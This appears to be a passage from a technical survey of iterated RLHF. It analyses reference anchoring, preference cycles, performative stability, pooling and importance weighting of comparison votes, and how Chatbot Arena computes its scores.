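With on-policy pairs, w_t(y, z) is proportional to π_t(y)π_t(z). In the last step, the KL penalty can hold the new policy close to a fixed reference or to the previous policy. With ideal training, the two versions are

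- fixed reference: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(r_t(y)/β),
- previous policy: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · e^(r_t(y)/β).

With a fixed reference, the new policy depends only on the latest reward. If each policy serves as the reference for the next, the rewards add up:

π_T(y) ∝ π_0(y) · e^((r_0(y) + … + r_{T−1}(y))/β).

If the reward never changed, ten rounds that each moved the anchor to the latest model would have the same effect as one round with a tenth of the penalty coefficient β. Moving the anchor every round therefore steadily weakens the constraint to stay close to the starting model, even if β stays the same.

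Chen and colleagues note that developers refresh the reference model from time to time. They cover the range between a fixed reference (α = 0) and the previous policy (α = 1) by setting the reference proportional to π_t^α · π_ref^(1−α). Their analysis uses IPO, which replaces the fitted reward with the average win rate. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) studies a similar loop with a fixed reference. It shows that when preferences are weak, the first round is nearly the same as RLHF in which each response's reward is its average preference over the reference policy.

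### Four rounds of the running example

Suppose the starting policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, β is 1, and judges cast unlimited votes in each round. Each cell of the table gives A's score minus B's, followed by the new policy's percentages of A, B and C. In the pooled column, the team refits the reward on an equal number of comparisons from every round so far.

| Round | Fresh pairs, previous policy as anchor | Pooled pairs, previous policy as anchor | Fresh pairs, fixed reference |
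|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.24; 35, 45, 20 | −0.24; 35, 45, 20 | −0.24; 35, 45, 20 |
| 2 | +0.18; 46, 49, 5 | +0.02; 42, 52, 6 | +0.18; 44, 37, 19 |
| 3 | +0.35; 56, 43, 1 | +0.17; 48, 50, 1 | +0.19; 43, 36, 21 |
| 4 | +0.39; 66, 34, 0.4 | +0.25; 55, 45, 0.3 | +0.16; 43, 36, 21 |

The first reward scores B above A because C makes up half the samples, and comparisons with C raise B's score relative to A's. Training on that reward cuts C to 20% of the samples, which is below the one-third threshold, so the second reward scores A above B.

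When the previous policy is the anchor, A's lead approaches 0.41, the log-odds of its true win rate against B, and A's share reaches about 96% after ten rounds. With a fixed reference, the policy stops changing after three or four rounds and keeps producing all three responses. The leading response depends on β. At β = 2, each response ends with a one-third share. A larger β leaves C above one third and B ahead, while a smaller β puts A ahead.

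The reversal is abrupt when β is small. With a fixed reference and β = 0.1, the policy produces B 92% of the time after the first round and A 98% of the time after the second, then changes little in later rounds.

Pooling comparisons across rounds slows the switch from B to A. A and B are almost tied in the second reward, and the policy starts producing more A than B after the fourth round instead of the third. The switch is slower still if the team collects twice as many comparisons in the first round as in each later one. B then leads by 0.05 in the second reward, and A moves ahead only in the third. With a fixed reference, pooling can't change where the loop settles, because if the policy stops changing, its own pairs eventually make up nearly the whole pool.

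Evaluation against the starting policy can be misleading. In the first column, the policy's win rate against the starting policy rises to 64.3% in the third round, then declines toward 62.5%, which is A's win rate against the starting policy. Each new policy still beats the one before it. A developer could mistake the decline for damage from over-training, when it happens because the loop is optimizing against a newer policy.

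### Scores from different rounds

Reward scores from different rounds are not on the same scale. Each fit adds its own arbitrary constant to the scores for each prompt, so a rise in average reward between rounds isn't evidence of improvement. The gaps between responses' scores aren't comparable either. In the first column of the table, B's lead over C falls from 1.51 to 1.39, 1.25 and 1.09, although B beats C 90% of the time throughout.

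Adding a constant to all of a Bradley–Terry reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change its preferences, so models from different rounds can have different constants. These constants cancel when a team averages the models and compares two responses to the same prompt, but not when it takes the lowest score that any model gives. For example, adding 10 to all of one model's scores for a prompt would usually stop that model from giving the lowest score. A team that wants to use the minimum has to align the constants first, for instance by shifting each model's scores so that a fixed set of responses to each prompt averages zero.

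### When majorities form a cycle

Now suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. With on-policy pairs,

W(C) = 0.5 + 0.2(π(A) − π(B)),

and the same formula holds for the other two after relabeling. C therefore ranks first when A makes up more than a third of the samples and B makes up less than a third. Once a single response dominates, the top reward goes to whichever response beats it.

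In one example, the reference is fixed and uniform, β = 0.1, and the starting policy produces A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. After one round, the policy produces C 87% of the time. After the second it produces B 99.6% of the time, and after the third it produces A more than 99.9% of the time. Then C returns, and the sequence repeats every three rounds. Once the cycle is under way, each policy beats its predecessor about 70% of the time. A team that tested every new model only against the last one would therefore see steady progress despite the cycle, and which response users got would depend on the round in which the team stopped.

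With β = 1 the same loop settles. Every response is within four percentage points of one third after two rounds. The boundary follows from a short calculation. Near an even split the score gaps are small, so r(y) is about 4(W(y) − 1/2), up to a constant. One round with a fixed reference then multiplies the policy's distance from the even split by

4a/(√3 · β),

where a is the majority's margin above one half, here 0.2. The loop returns to the even split if β is above 0.46 and moves away from it if β is smaller.

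If the penalty is anchored to the previous round's policy, each round multiplies the swings near the even split by √(1 + (0.46/β)²). This factor exceeds 1 for every β, so a stronger penalty slows the process but doesn't stop it. At β = 1, the swings grow by about 10% a round, and a full cycle takes about 15 rounds.

Chen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for IPO. Since IPO uses the win rate itself, without the factor of 4, a fully on-policy loop with a fixed reference becomes unstable only when the penalty weight falls below 0.12. They also prove that such a loop converges from any starting point if a bound involving the preference table holds, which for this cycle requires a penalty weight above 0.17. Drawing some responses from a fixed outside source makes the loop more stable, because it weakens the feedback from the policy to the pairs. They report the same qualitative behavior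 for DPO.

They find a different problem when preferences have a consistent and sufficiently regular order, because the loop then always moves toward the top response. If the reference is the previous policy, all the probability ends up on that response. If the reference is partly fixed, the policy comes close to this when the penalty is weak. The developer may want this for a factual question, but it also means that every user who makes the same request for a poem gets the same poem.

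To test both predictions, they built preference tables, each comparing four responses, from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate responses on several attributes. They found 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 with a regular order, and simulated 3,000 rounds on each table. On average, the swings in the cyclic tables grew as the reference followed the policy more closely or the penalty weakened. The same changes drove the policies in the ordered tables toward a single response. However, they picked the attribute for each pair at random, which can create cycles by itself, so the count of 118 is weak evidence of how often human preferences are cyclic.

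### Fixed points and performative prediction

A policy π* is a fixed point if another round returns it unchanged. With a fixed reference, this requires

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(r*(y)/β),

where r* is the projection target for pairs drawn from π* itself. If the previous policy is the anchor, π* appears on both sides and cancels. Every response that π* produces must then have the same score, which means that each wins exactly half the time against π*. The even split satisfies this in the cycle. No mixture of A, B and C does in the running example, so that loop can only end on a single response. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for groups of agents that each stay close to their neighbors' current average. Because the anchor moves every round, the steps do not optimize any fixed objective, and in general there is no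 fixed point that keeps every response in play.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of such loops, in which a model's predictions change the data it is later trained on. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. In RLHF, a reward model is performatively stable if a team would get the same model back after training a policy on it, collecting comparisons of that policy's responses and refitting.

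They prove that repeated refitting converges to a unique stable model under three conditions:

- The loss curves upward by at least some amount γ in every direction.
- Its gradient changes at most L times as fast as the parameters or the data.
- A change in the parameters shifts the data distribution by at most ε times as much, with ε < γ/L.

If any of these conditions fails, refitting may never converge. In one simple counterexample, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 otherwise, so the refitted prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

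*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) applies this theory to RLHF and concludes that the third condition generally fails, because a small change in the reward can produce a large change in the optimized policy. This happens because the formula for the ideal policy divides every change in the reward by β. The first condition is also doubtful. The Bradley–Terry loss flattens as score gaps grow, so its curvature has no positive lower bound unless something limits the scores.

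A stable reward may well exist even when refitting doesn't find it. Perdomo and colleagues show that one exists if the parameters are bounded, the loss is convex and continuous, and the data distribution changes smoothly enough. In the cycle, the even split is a fixed point at every β, but refitting moves away from it when β is below 0.46.

A stable reward fits votes on the current policy's responses as well as any score can, but it can still misstate most of the individual win rates. In the restricted-policy example by Shi and colleagues, the uniform policy is online DPO's only fixed point, although RLHF does better. A team also shouldn't look for the reward model with the lowest loss on the data it brings about, called "performatively optimal" in the theory, because a reward could achieve a low loss by steering the policy toward lopsided pairs, whose winners are easy to predict.

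### What pooling does to the loop

Refitting on pooled data from all past rounds can settle a loop that would otherwise cycle. In the counterexample with alternating predictions, a model refitted on all past outcomes predicts their average, which approaches one half. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) generalizes this. A single stable model may not exist, and finding one can be computationally intractable when it does. But if a team refits on all the data so far each round and then picks at random among the models from all rounds, the random mixture approaches stability. On average over the data the mixture produces, the most that any single model could improve on the mixture's fit shrinks roughly like log(T)/T over T rounds, however the data respond to the model.

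This guarantee assumes a strongly convex loss, which a penalty on large scores would provide. A more elaborate update achieves a similar rate for the plain logistic loss. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) finds stable mixtures with exponentially fewer deployments. This would matter a great deal in RLHF, where every deployment requires a new round of labeling.

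For the 70% cycle with a fixed uniform reference, the calculation near the even split also supports pooling. Each new batch makes up a smaller share of the pool, so it can't push the reward far past the balance point, and a pool already close to balanced settles at any β. But settling may take very many rounds when β is small, and developers run only a few (six for Llama 3).

If the fitted models include the true preferences, pooling is safe simply because old and new pairs all support the same answer. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a loop that pools all past votes, keeps a fixed reference and compares one response from the current policy with one from the reference. The paper proves that the loop's total shortfall grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, though the bound also grows exponentially as β shrinks. The proof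 requires the fitted models to include the true preferences, so it doesn't apply to a case like A, B and C.

Munos and colleagues argue that repeated rounds are a further reason to use a preference model, because a team must completely relearn a reward model after each round but can keep a preference model and extend it with new votes. This stops the training target from shifting between rounds, but a policy trained to beat its current self can still cycle around the equilibrium. To prevent this, their algorithm, Nash-MD, trains against a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. They prove that the latest policy then converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game at a rate proportional to 1/T, where T is the number of iterations.

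### Experiments with repeated rounds

Wolf and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of ways to organize repeated rounds of RLHF. They fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, then ran four rounds of RLHF with PPO. In each round, they sampled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions from the current policy and used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, in place of human judges, to label the better response in each pair. They trained reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters on these labels, then measured the policy's score under the gold model, mostly over eight random seeds.

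| Choice | Options | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | Latest round only; equal-sized sample from all rounds; all pairs from all rounds | All pairs best, sample slightly better than latest only |
| Reward | Latest model; average of all models; lowest score; averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Starting policy | Fine-tuned model; previous policy; interpolation between them | Fine-tuned model most reliable |

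All the versions that used the latest reward model and restarted from the fine-tuned model did much better than a single round of RLHF. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the fine-tuned model passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at that divergence. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and some gap between the trained and gold rewards remained in every version.

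By the fourth round, the version that used all the pairs had trained on four times as many as the others, so its advantage could come from the extra data rather than from any value specific to old comparisons. The version trained on an equal-sized sample of old and new pairs is a fairer test, and it beat the latest-only version only slightly. With the number of labels fixed, the mix of old and new pairs seems to have mattered little here.

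In this experiment, the KL penalty always used the policy that began the round as its anchor, so restarting from the fine-tuned model corresponds to a fixed anchor and continuing from the previous policy corresponds to a moving one. The continued policies over-optimized again in the second round and didn't recover, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Interpolated policies improved steadily, but not enough to recover the worst runs. These results fit the formula in which rewards accumulate, since errors from early rounds stay in the policy. However, the penalty weight was only 0.0001, so the penalty was negligible in every version, and the difference probably came more from where training started than from the anchor.

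One conclusion changed with a larger reward model of 160 million parameters. By the fourth round, using the average or the lowest of the rewards from all rounds worked nearly as well as pooling all the data.

Every label in the experiment came from one judge model that gives each response a single score, so the judge couldn't produce a cycle or a reversal like the one between A and B. At the smaller setting, the trained models were at most a hundredth of the judge's size. The projection target could therefore still have moved because of a function-class gap, but the experiment can't separate this from the effects of limited data.

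### Why new comparisons help

Developers usually say they collect new comparisons to cover responses that are scarce in the reward model's training data. Wolf and colleagues trace the practice to Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant. Anthropic's team repeated the RLHF loop because the reward model was unreliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of data there. Feng and colleagues cite the same project and Meta's Llama 2 (2023) as examples of collecting new preferences during training to limit how far responses shift from the data the reward model was trained on.

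A second explanation is over-optimization. Even a reward model that is right on average overrates some responses by chance, and training makes the policy produce more of them. A new reward model has different errors, so the responses that the old one overrated lose their advantage. A third explanation is the shift in the projection target. The old scores can be exactly right for the old pairs and still misorder the current policy's responses.

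These explanations overlap in practice, since a reward model makes its largest errors where it has little data. They make different predictions, though:

| Change to the experiment | Missing coverage | Over-optimized errors | Shifting target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many more votes on the old policy's pairs | Helps little | Helps | Doesn't help |
| New reward model from another sample of the old policy's pairs | Helps little | Helps | Doesn't help |
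| Same votes on well-sampled pairs, weighted by the new policy | Doesn't help | Helps little | Gives the full benefit |
| A judge that follows one score exactly | Refreshing still helps | Refreshing still helps | Refreshing has no effect, if the network is flexible enough |

Leaving aside flexibility, the last row describes the experiment by Wolf and colleagues. Refreshing helped a great deal in that experiment, so improving coverage and reducing over-optimization can produce large gains even when the one-score rule holds. In Arena votes, the typical departure from that rule is small. The shifting target is therefore unlikely to be the main reason repeated rounds have worked so far.

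Small reward-model errors could still accumulate over many rounds if the reference policy is updated each round. At β = 0.1, the typical Arena misfit changes the relative probability of two responses by a factor of 2.3 in one round. If the misfit kept the same sign for ten rounds, the factor would be about 5,000. Nobody has measured whether these errors keep their sign.

Munos and colleagues showed that the choice of opponent can matter even without new labels. They trained summarization policies on one fixed preference model and had a larger language model compare the results. A policy trained against its current self beat one trained against the initial model 79% of the time. A policy trained against a blend weighted mostly toward its current self beat those two policies 59% and 84% of the time, respectively. The policy trained against the initial model beat that model 94.3% of the time,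 but the self-trained policy beat it 98.3% of the time. Since the policy trained to beat the initial model was worse even at that task, part of the difference must come from how well training worked, not from a change in the ideal answer. Munos and colleagues also caution that they did not tune each method separately.

The earlier fixed-response test for on-policy and off-policy pairs would also work for the whole loop. After each round, a team could calculate the new policy, reweight the existing votes to match it and refit the reward model. It could then repeat the whole calculation with the win rates replaced by those of the best Bradley–Terry fit. The reward would stay the same from round to round in this second run, so any change in the first run beyond sampling error would come from misspecification. The team could also use the same votes to check whether the loop settles, and at what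 β it stops settling.

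## Choosing a target distribution and correcting for the one sampled

When no set of scores fits the votes, the gap between two responses' rewards depends on how often judges see each pair as well as on how they vote. In the running example, A's lead over B can lie anywhere between −1.35 and 0.41. C comes last under every distribution, but the order of A and B depends on the distribution. A reported lead therefore means little unless the team also states the comparison distribution behind it. A team can accept whatever distribution its sampling produced, or choose a target distribution and weight the votes to match.

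### Four candidate targets

Suppose the reference policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Repeated rounds of RLHF with a fixed reference and β = 1 then converge to probabilities of 0.43, 0.36 and 0.21. The developer deploys the resulting policy at a temperature of 0.5, applied to whole responses.

| Target | Shares of A, B, C | A's score minus B's | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
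| Every pair equally | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 | Ranking a fixed list |
| Reference policy | 25%, 25%, 50% | −0.24 | Finding improvements on the starting model |
| Expected final policy | 43%, 36%, 21% | +0.16 | Late training |
| What users will see | 52%, 36%, 12% | +0.26 | Deciding whether to release |

Weighting every pair equally makes sense when the items being compared form a natural list, such as the models on a leaderboard. Responses to a prompt have no natural list, because most possible texts are gibberish and a list compiled from samples gives more weight to any response sampled more than once.

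The reference policy is easy to sample and known before training starts. Scores fitted to it are highest for the responses that most often beat the model's current output. They are a good guide for the first steps of training, but become a poor one once the policy has moved away from the reference.

Targeting the expected final policy concentrates the reward model's accuracy where it will have to separate good responses from slightly better ones. But the final policy depends on the reward, so a team has to forecast it from a pilot run or approach it in stages. A policy that almost always produces the same response is also a bad target, because most of its pairs compare that response with itself.

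Deployment may use a different temperature and different prompts, so the responses users see can differ from those sampled from the final policy. Users also mostly see one response at a time, so the team has to choose what to compare it with. For a release decision, the natural choice would be a response from the version users have now or from a competitor's model.

A mixture of the reference policy and a forecast of the final policy seems the most defensible target distribution for training. It covers the responses the policy will produce as it is optimized, and doesn't require an exact forecast.

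### Weighting the votes

Write τ_ij for the target share of the pair i and j, and w_ij for its share of the comparisons that judges actually made. Importance weighting multiplies each vote's loss by the ratio of the two:

L_τ(r) = −(1/n) Σ_t (τ_t/w_t) log σ(r(winner_t) − r(loser_t)),

where t runs over the n votes and τ_t and w_t are the shares of the pair in vote t. Each pair turns up with frequency w_ij and counts τ_ij/w_ij each time, so with enough votes its total weight is τ_ij. The fit then converges to the projection target for τ.

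The method comes from *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000). Under covariate shift, the inputs follow one distribution in training and another in use, while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Here the input is the response pair and the outcome is the vote.

In the running example, suppose a team has 10,000 votes, of which 5% compare A with B and 47.5% compare each of the other two pairs. Without weighting, B's fitted reward is 0.88 higher than A's. To target an equal share for each pair, the team gives each A–B vote a weight of 6.67 and every other vote a weight of 0.70, which restores the tie between A and B.

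The correction costs precision because a few votes now carry much of the weight. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which as a share of n is

1/Σ(τ_ij²/w_ij) = 1/(0.111/0.05 + 2 × 0.111/0.475) ≈ 0.37.

By this measure, the 10,000 votes are equivalent to about 3,700. For comparing A with B, they are equivalent to even fewer, because that comparison relies mostly on the 500 votes that got the large weight. The standard error of A's lead is about 0.07, which is what 1,900 equally spread votes would give.

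Weighting also requires overlap, meaning that judges must have compared every pair in the target. If they never compared A with B, weighting can't supply the missing votes. If A–B makes up only 0.1% of comparisons, weighting is possible, but the effective sample size falls below 1% of the actual sample size.

### Why this is hard for language-model responses

The example assumes that the team knows each pair's share. In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007) identify estimating the ratio accurately as one of the key tasks in correcting for covariate shift. With language-model outputs, almost no pair of responses appears more than once, so the team can't estimate the shares by counting.

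If both responses came independently from a known model ρ, and the target is independent sampling from μ, the team can calculate the ratio from the two models' own probabilities:

μ(y)μ(z)/(ρ(y)ρ(z)).

The problem is that this ratio varies widely. The ideal policy from the earlier calculation, with percentile rewards and β = 0.1, is only 1.3 nats from the starting policy. Yet when samples from the starting policy are reweighted to match it, their effective size is 20% of the actual number for single responses and 4% for pairs. In general, the effective share for pairs is at most e^(−2·KL), where KL is the divergence of the target policy from the sampling policy. Ordinary on-policy training reached 21.5 nats in the PILAF experiments. At that divergence, a single comparison would get nearly all the weight in any dataset a team could afford.

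A large network also weakens the correction. If most pairs have one vote each and the network can fit nearly all of them, little error remains for the weights to redistribute. The weights then affect the learned scores mainly when training stops early or penalizes large scores.

A team can limit the largest weights, which stabilizes the fit but moves it away from the stated target. It can also group similar responses and weight the groups, or correct in small steps, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does. The paper shows that standard RLHF may miss the optimal policy even with unlimited training data, because the policy moves away from the responses used to train the reward model. Refitting a weighted reward model after every policy update would be ideal but would take too much computation, so the proposed method makes many policy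 updates between weighted refits. In the paper's illustration, ordinary training stalls early, while refitting the reward model after 200,000 samples lets the policy keep improving.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model instead of weighting its training comparisons. Its method, DIAL, takes a reward model trained on off-policy pairs and keeps adapting it to the current policy's responses during PPO. Training went faster and the policy generalized better to a separate test set. But the experiment measured success by a single "true" reward, so its results are more about coverage than about preferences that no set of scores can fit. A team using such a method also couldn't easily say which distribution of comparisons its final scores refer to.

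### What Chatbot Arena's scores refer to

Chatbot Arena already uses importance weighting. Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the probability of sampling its pair of models, which makes τ uniform over pairs. This is practical because the same pairs recur. In January 2024, Arena had about 243,000 votes on 50 models, or roughly 200 per pair. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which computes the current leaderboards, also includes reweighting for models with fewer battles.

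The uniform target covers only the pairs of models. Prompts and voters still come in whatever proportions the site attracts, and those proportions can greatly affect the results. When Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge responses to 30 sampled prompts per topic, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B 97% of the time on Python game programming but only 53% on movie recommendations.

In May 2026, Arena changed this mix by counting votes from direct chats that it had turned into battles between two random models, which it had been doing with 10% of direct chats (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). These battles have longer queries, harder prompts and more coding, and Arena warned that scores might shift slightly as it added older votes of this kind. It also found that these voters favored the model on the left, and models from the same organization as the one that wrote the earlier turns. Arena added a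 term to the Bradley–Terry fit for each bias. Those terms address the biases, but the scores still reflect the change in prompts.

Chiang and colleagues also propose a nonparametric score that doesn't assume Bradley–Terry. Pick one model as the zero point and call it model 1. Then take every route that passes through all the models and ends at model m, add up the log-odds along it, and average over routes. Most terms cancel, because routes cross each pair not involving m equally often in both directions. With ℓ(i, j) for the log-odds that i beats j and ℓ(1, 1) = 0, this leaves

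s(m) = average over m′ ≠ m of [ ℓ(m, m′) + ℓ(m′, 1) ].

If the Bradley–Terry model holds, these are the usual Bradley–Terry scores. Otherwise, they are still a fixed function of the win rates, so how often users see each pair affects only how precisely the scores are estimated.

The choice of zero point can change the ranking, though. In the running example, A leads B by 0.41 if model 1 is C, but B leads A by 0.47 if model 1 is A or B. This happens because the formula treats direct results against model 1 differently from other results. The effect shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of models, so it would be small on a leaderboard with a hundred models.

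### A fixed projection of the log-odds

Frauen and colleagues avoid a special zero point. For each prompt, they find the scores whose differences come closest to the log-odds of all pairs in squared distance, counting every pair equally. With K models this gives

r(j) = (1/K) Σ_k ℓ(j, k),

the average log-odds of j against the whole list, counting j against itself as zero. They then average the scores over prompts. The framework also allows other rules, including the average win rate and rank centrality. Rank centrality imagines a rater who keeps moving from the current model to another, with probability proportional to how often the other one beats it. A model's score is the share of time that the rater spends on it.

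Applied to A, B and C, these rules disagree even though all of them treat every pair alike:

| Rule | Result for A and B |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry by maximum likelihood | Tie |
| Average win rate against the others | Tie, at 65% |
| Least squares on log-odds | B ahead by 0.18 |
| Rank centrality | A ahead, 41% to 36% |

Least squares raises B's score for its 90% win rate over C, because log-odds grow steeply as a win rate approaches 100%. Rank centrality gives more weight to wins over strong opponents, which raises A's score. So a team that uses a rule other than maximum likelihood has to report the rule along with the distribution.

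To estimate any of these scores, Frauen and colleagues first train a model to predict each pair's win rate on each prompt and put its predictions into the formula. Then they correct the result with real votes. Each vote contributes the model's prediction error on that vote, multiplied by how strongly the pair's win rate affects the score and divided by the probability that the pair was selected for labeling. The inverse probabilities therefore scale only the prediction errors, which are small if the model is good.

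On synthetic data with 3,000 observations, the correction reduced the error in the log-odds scores from 0.22 to 0.08. Intervals meant to contain the true scores 95% of the time did so in 90% of runs with the correction and 5% without it. An estimator that assumed Bradley–Terry was more accurate when the assumption held and less accurate when it failed. On 32,980 Arena prompts and 20 models, all three rules gave rankings close to the published one, though the log-odds ranking differed from it most.

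Frauen and colleagues list lack of overlap as a key practical limitation, because very small selection probabilities still make the correction unstable. They also require that, given the prompt, whether a pair gets labeled doesn't depend on how the vote would go. A filter that drops narrow wins, like the one applied to Llama 3's comparisons, would violate this requirement.

### Discounting near-duplicates

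A uniform target over a list of responses gives extra weight to any response that appears in several versions. To correct this, Procaccia and colleagues describe each response by a vector of features and assign each point in the space of possible responses to the nearest response on the list. The weight of y, v(y), is the share of the space assigned to y, with ties split evenly. The loss weights the term for each pair (y, z) by v(y)v(z).

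In their illustration, the space is a square and three responses sit at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1) takes most of the weight from (1, 1). The two have a combined weight of 0.42, and the weights of the other responses fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. As the copy moves closer to the original, the changes in the combined weight and in the other two weights vanish. Judges also treat the copy and the original increasingly alike, so the loss function barely changes. Procaccia and colleagues use this to prove that the weighted estimator is robust to approximate clones, again assuming that preferences change gradually.

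In the running example, adding an exact copy of C would split C's weight between the two copies, and A and B would stay tied if they were tied before. Whether they are tied depends on the feature space. If C sits in a sparsely covered region and represents half of the space, while A and B each represent a quarter, B leads by 0.24 even without a copy. Procaccia and colleagues show that their loss approximates the loss over the entire space, where each unlisted response is assigned the votes of its nearest listed neighbor. The estimator therefore has its own target distribution, which is uniform over the feature space.

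Whether that target is sensible depends on the features. In the team's test with descriptions of Paris, the space was a unit cube of text-embedding values, and most points in such a cube probably don't correspond to anything a person would write. An odd response far from the rest can also get a large weight. Still, the weighted estimator's average rewards for food, art and romance stayed roughly the same, as intended, when the team added near-copies, whereas the near-copies had changed which topic ranked highest under the standard fit. Other choices of space gave similar results. The theorem doesn't cover this test, because each response appeared in only one comparison. The team suggests grouping responses so that each group has enough votes.

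In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) use theory and simulations calibrated to Arena data to show when a developer can gain leaderboard rank by submitting several variants of essentially the same model. The advantage they study comes from noise, because the luckiest of several entries will look better than it is. Discounting near-copies would keep the extra entries from shifting other models' scores, but the developer would still benefit from having several chances at a lucky score.

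### Predicting the pair instead of scoring the response

All these corrections still give each response a single score. The preference model of Munos and colleagues instead predicts the winner of each pair directly. With unlimited votes, it would learn A's 60% win rate over B under any of the earlier weightings. AuxDPO can't remove this kind of dependence on the weighting, because it restores a true reward that the policy couldn't express, and no such reward exists here.

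The comparison distribution still affects how well a preference model learns. If only 50 of 1,000 votes are between A and B, the standard error of A's win rate against B is 7 percentage points. For language-model responses, the network must predict nearly every pair from votes on other pairs, and it will be least reliable where judges have compared few similar pairs.

A policy trained on these predictions also needs an opponent. If the team trains it to beat samples from a fixed μ, the best response is the one with the highest win rate against μ, and A and B still swap ranks when C's share passes one third. The dependence on μ now comes from the training objective instead of the labels. This is an improvement because the team can state μ, change it without collecting new labels, and see what difference that makes.

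Munos and colleagues avoid a fixed opponent by looking for an equilibrium,

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π beats π′),

which is the policy that does best against its worst opponent. In the running example this is always A, which beats both rivals. In the 70% cycle it is the even mixture. With a KL penalty, they prove that exactly one equilibrium exists, but it depends on the reference policy. The pairs that judges saw don't enter the definition at all, and the limit on Nash learning's distortion likewise holds for any comparison distribution that covers every pair.

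Equilibria also react less abruptly to small changes. In one of the paper's examples, three types of annotator are almost equally common and their majority preferences form a cycle. When one type goes from slightly less common than the others to slightly more common, reward training switches from always producing one response to always producing another, while the equilibrium's probabilities barely change. A reward model this close to a tie would be just as sensitive to small changes in the comparison distribution.

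A team that still wants scores can use a preference model to predict win rates for pairs from any target distribution, then fit Bradley–Terry to those predictions. The predictions may be wrong on pairs unlike any that judges saw, so this approach also needs the sampled and target distributions to overlap.

### Checks on a particular dataset

A developer can measure how much the reward model depends on the choice of pairs by fitting it to the same votes under two weightings, such as the original sampling weights and weights that match a forecast of the final policy. If Bradley–Terry holds and the network can express the reward, both fits approach the same scores as the number of votes grows. The comparison should cover score gaps as well as rankings, because policy training divides the gaps by β. To check whether a difference is just noise, the developer can resample the votes many times and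 refit both versions to each sample. With 1,000 votes spread equally over A, B and C, reweighting to shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 moves A's lead from 0 to 0.34, and the standard error of that change is about 0.05. For a neural network, training twice with the same vote weights and different random seeds shows how much of the change is ordinary training variation. If the effective sample size is very small, finding no clear change is only weak evidence that the weighting doesn't matter.

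Testing the one-score rule itself requires repeated votes on the same responses, which most preference datasets lack. A team can set aside some triples of responses, collect many votes on all three pairs and calculate

D = ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) − ℓ(A, C).

Bradley–Terry implies D = 0. The running example has D = 1.75, with a standard error of 0.45 after 100 votes per pair, so one triple would be enough to detect the misfit. The typical misfit on Arena corresponds to a D of about 0.25, and the team would have to pool many triples to detect it. It should average D² rather than D, because the sign of D depends on how the responses are labeled, and then subtract the part due to sampling noise. A hundred triples with 100 votes per pair, or 30,000 votes in total, would usually be enough. The team should choose the triples before seeing any votes on them, since picking the ones that look inconsistent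 would exaggerate the misfit.

Both checks are easier to interpret if the team has logged how it drew each pair. A useful record includes the model, checkpoint and temperature behind each response, whether the two draws were independent, any score or ranking used to select the pair, the probability of that selection, and any filter applied after the vote. The selection probability is the easiest item to lose. An active-querying rule calculates it from the current reward model, so once later votes have updated that model, the team may be unable to reconstruct the weight the comparison needs.
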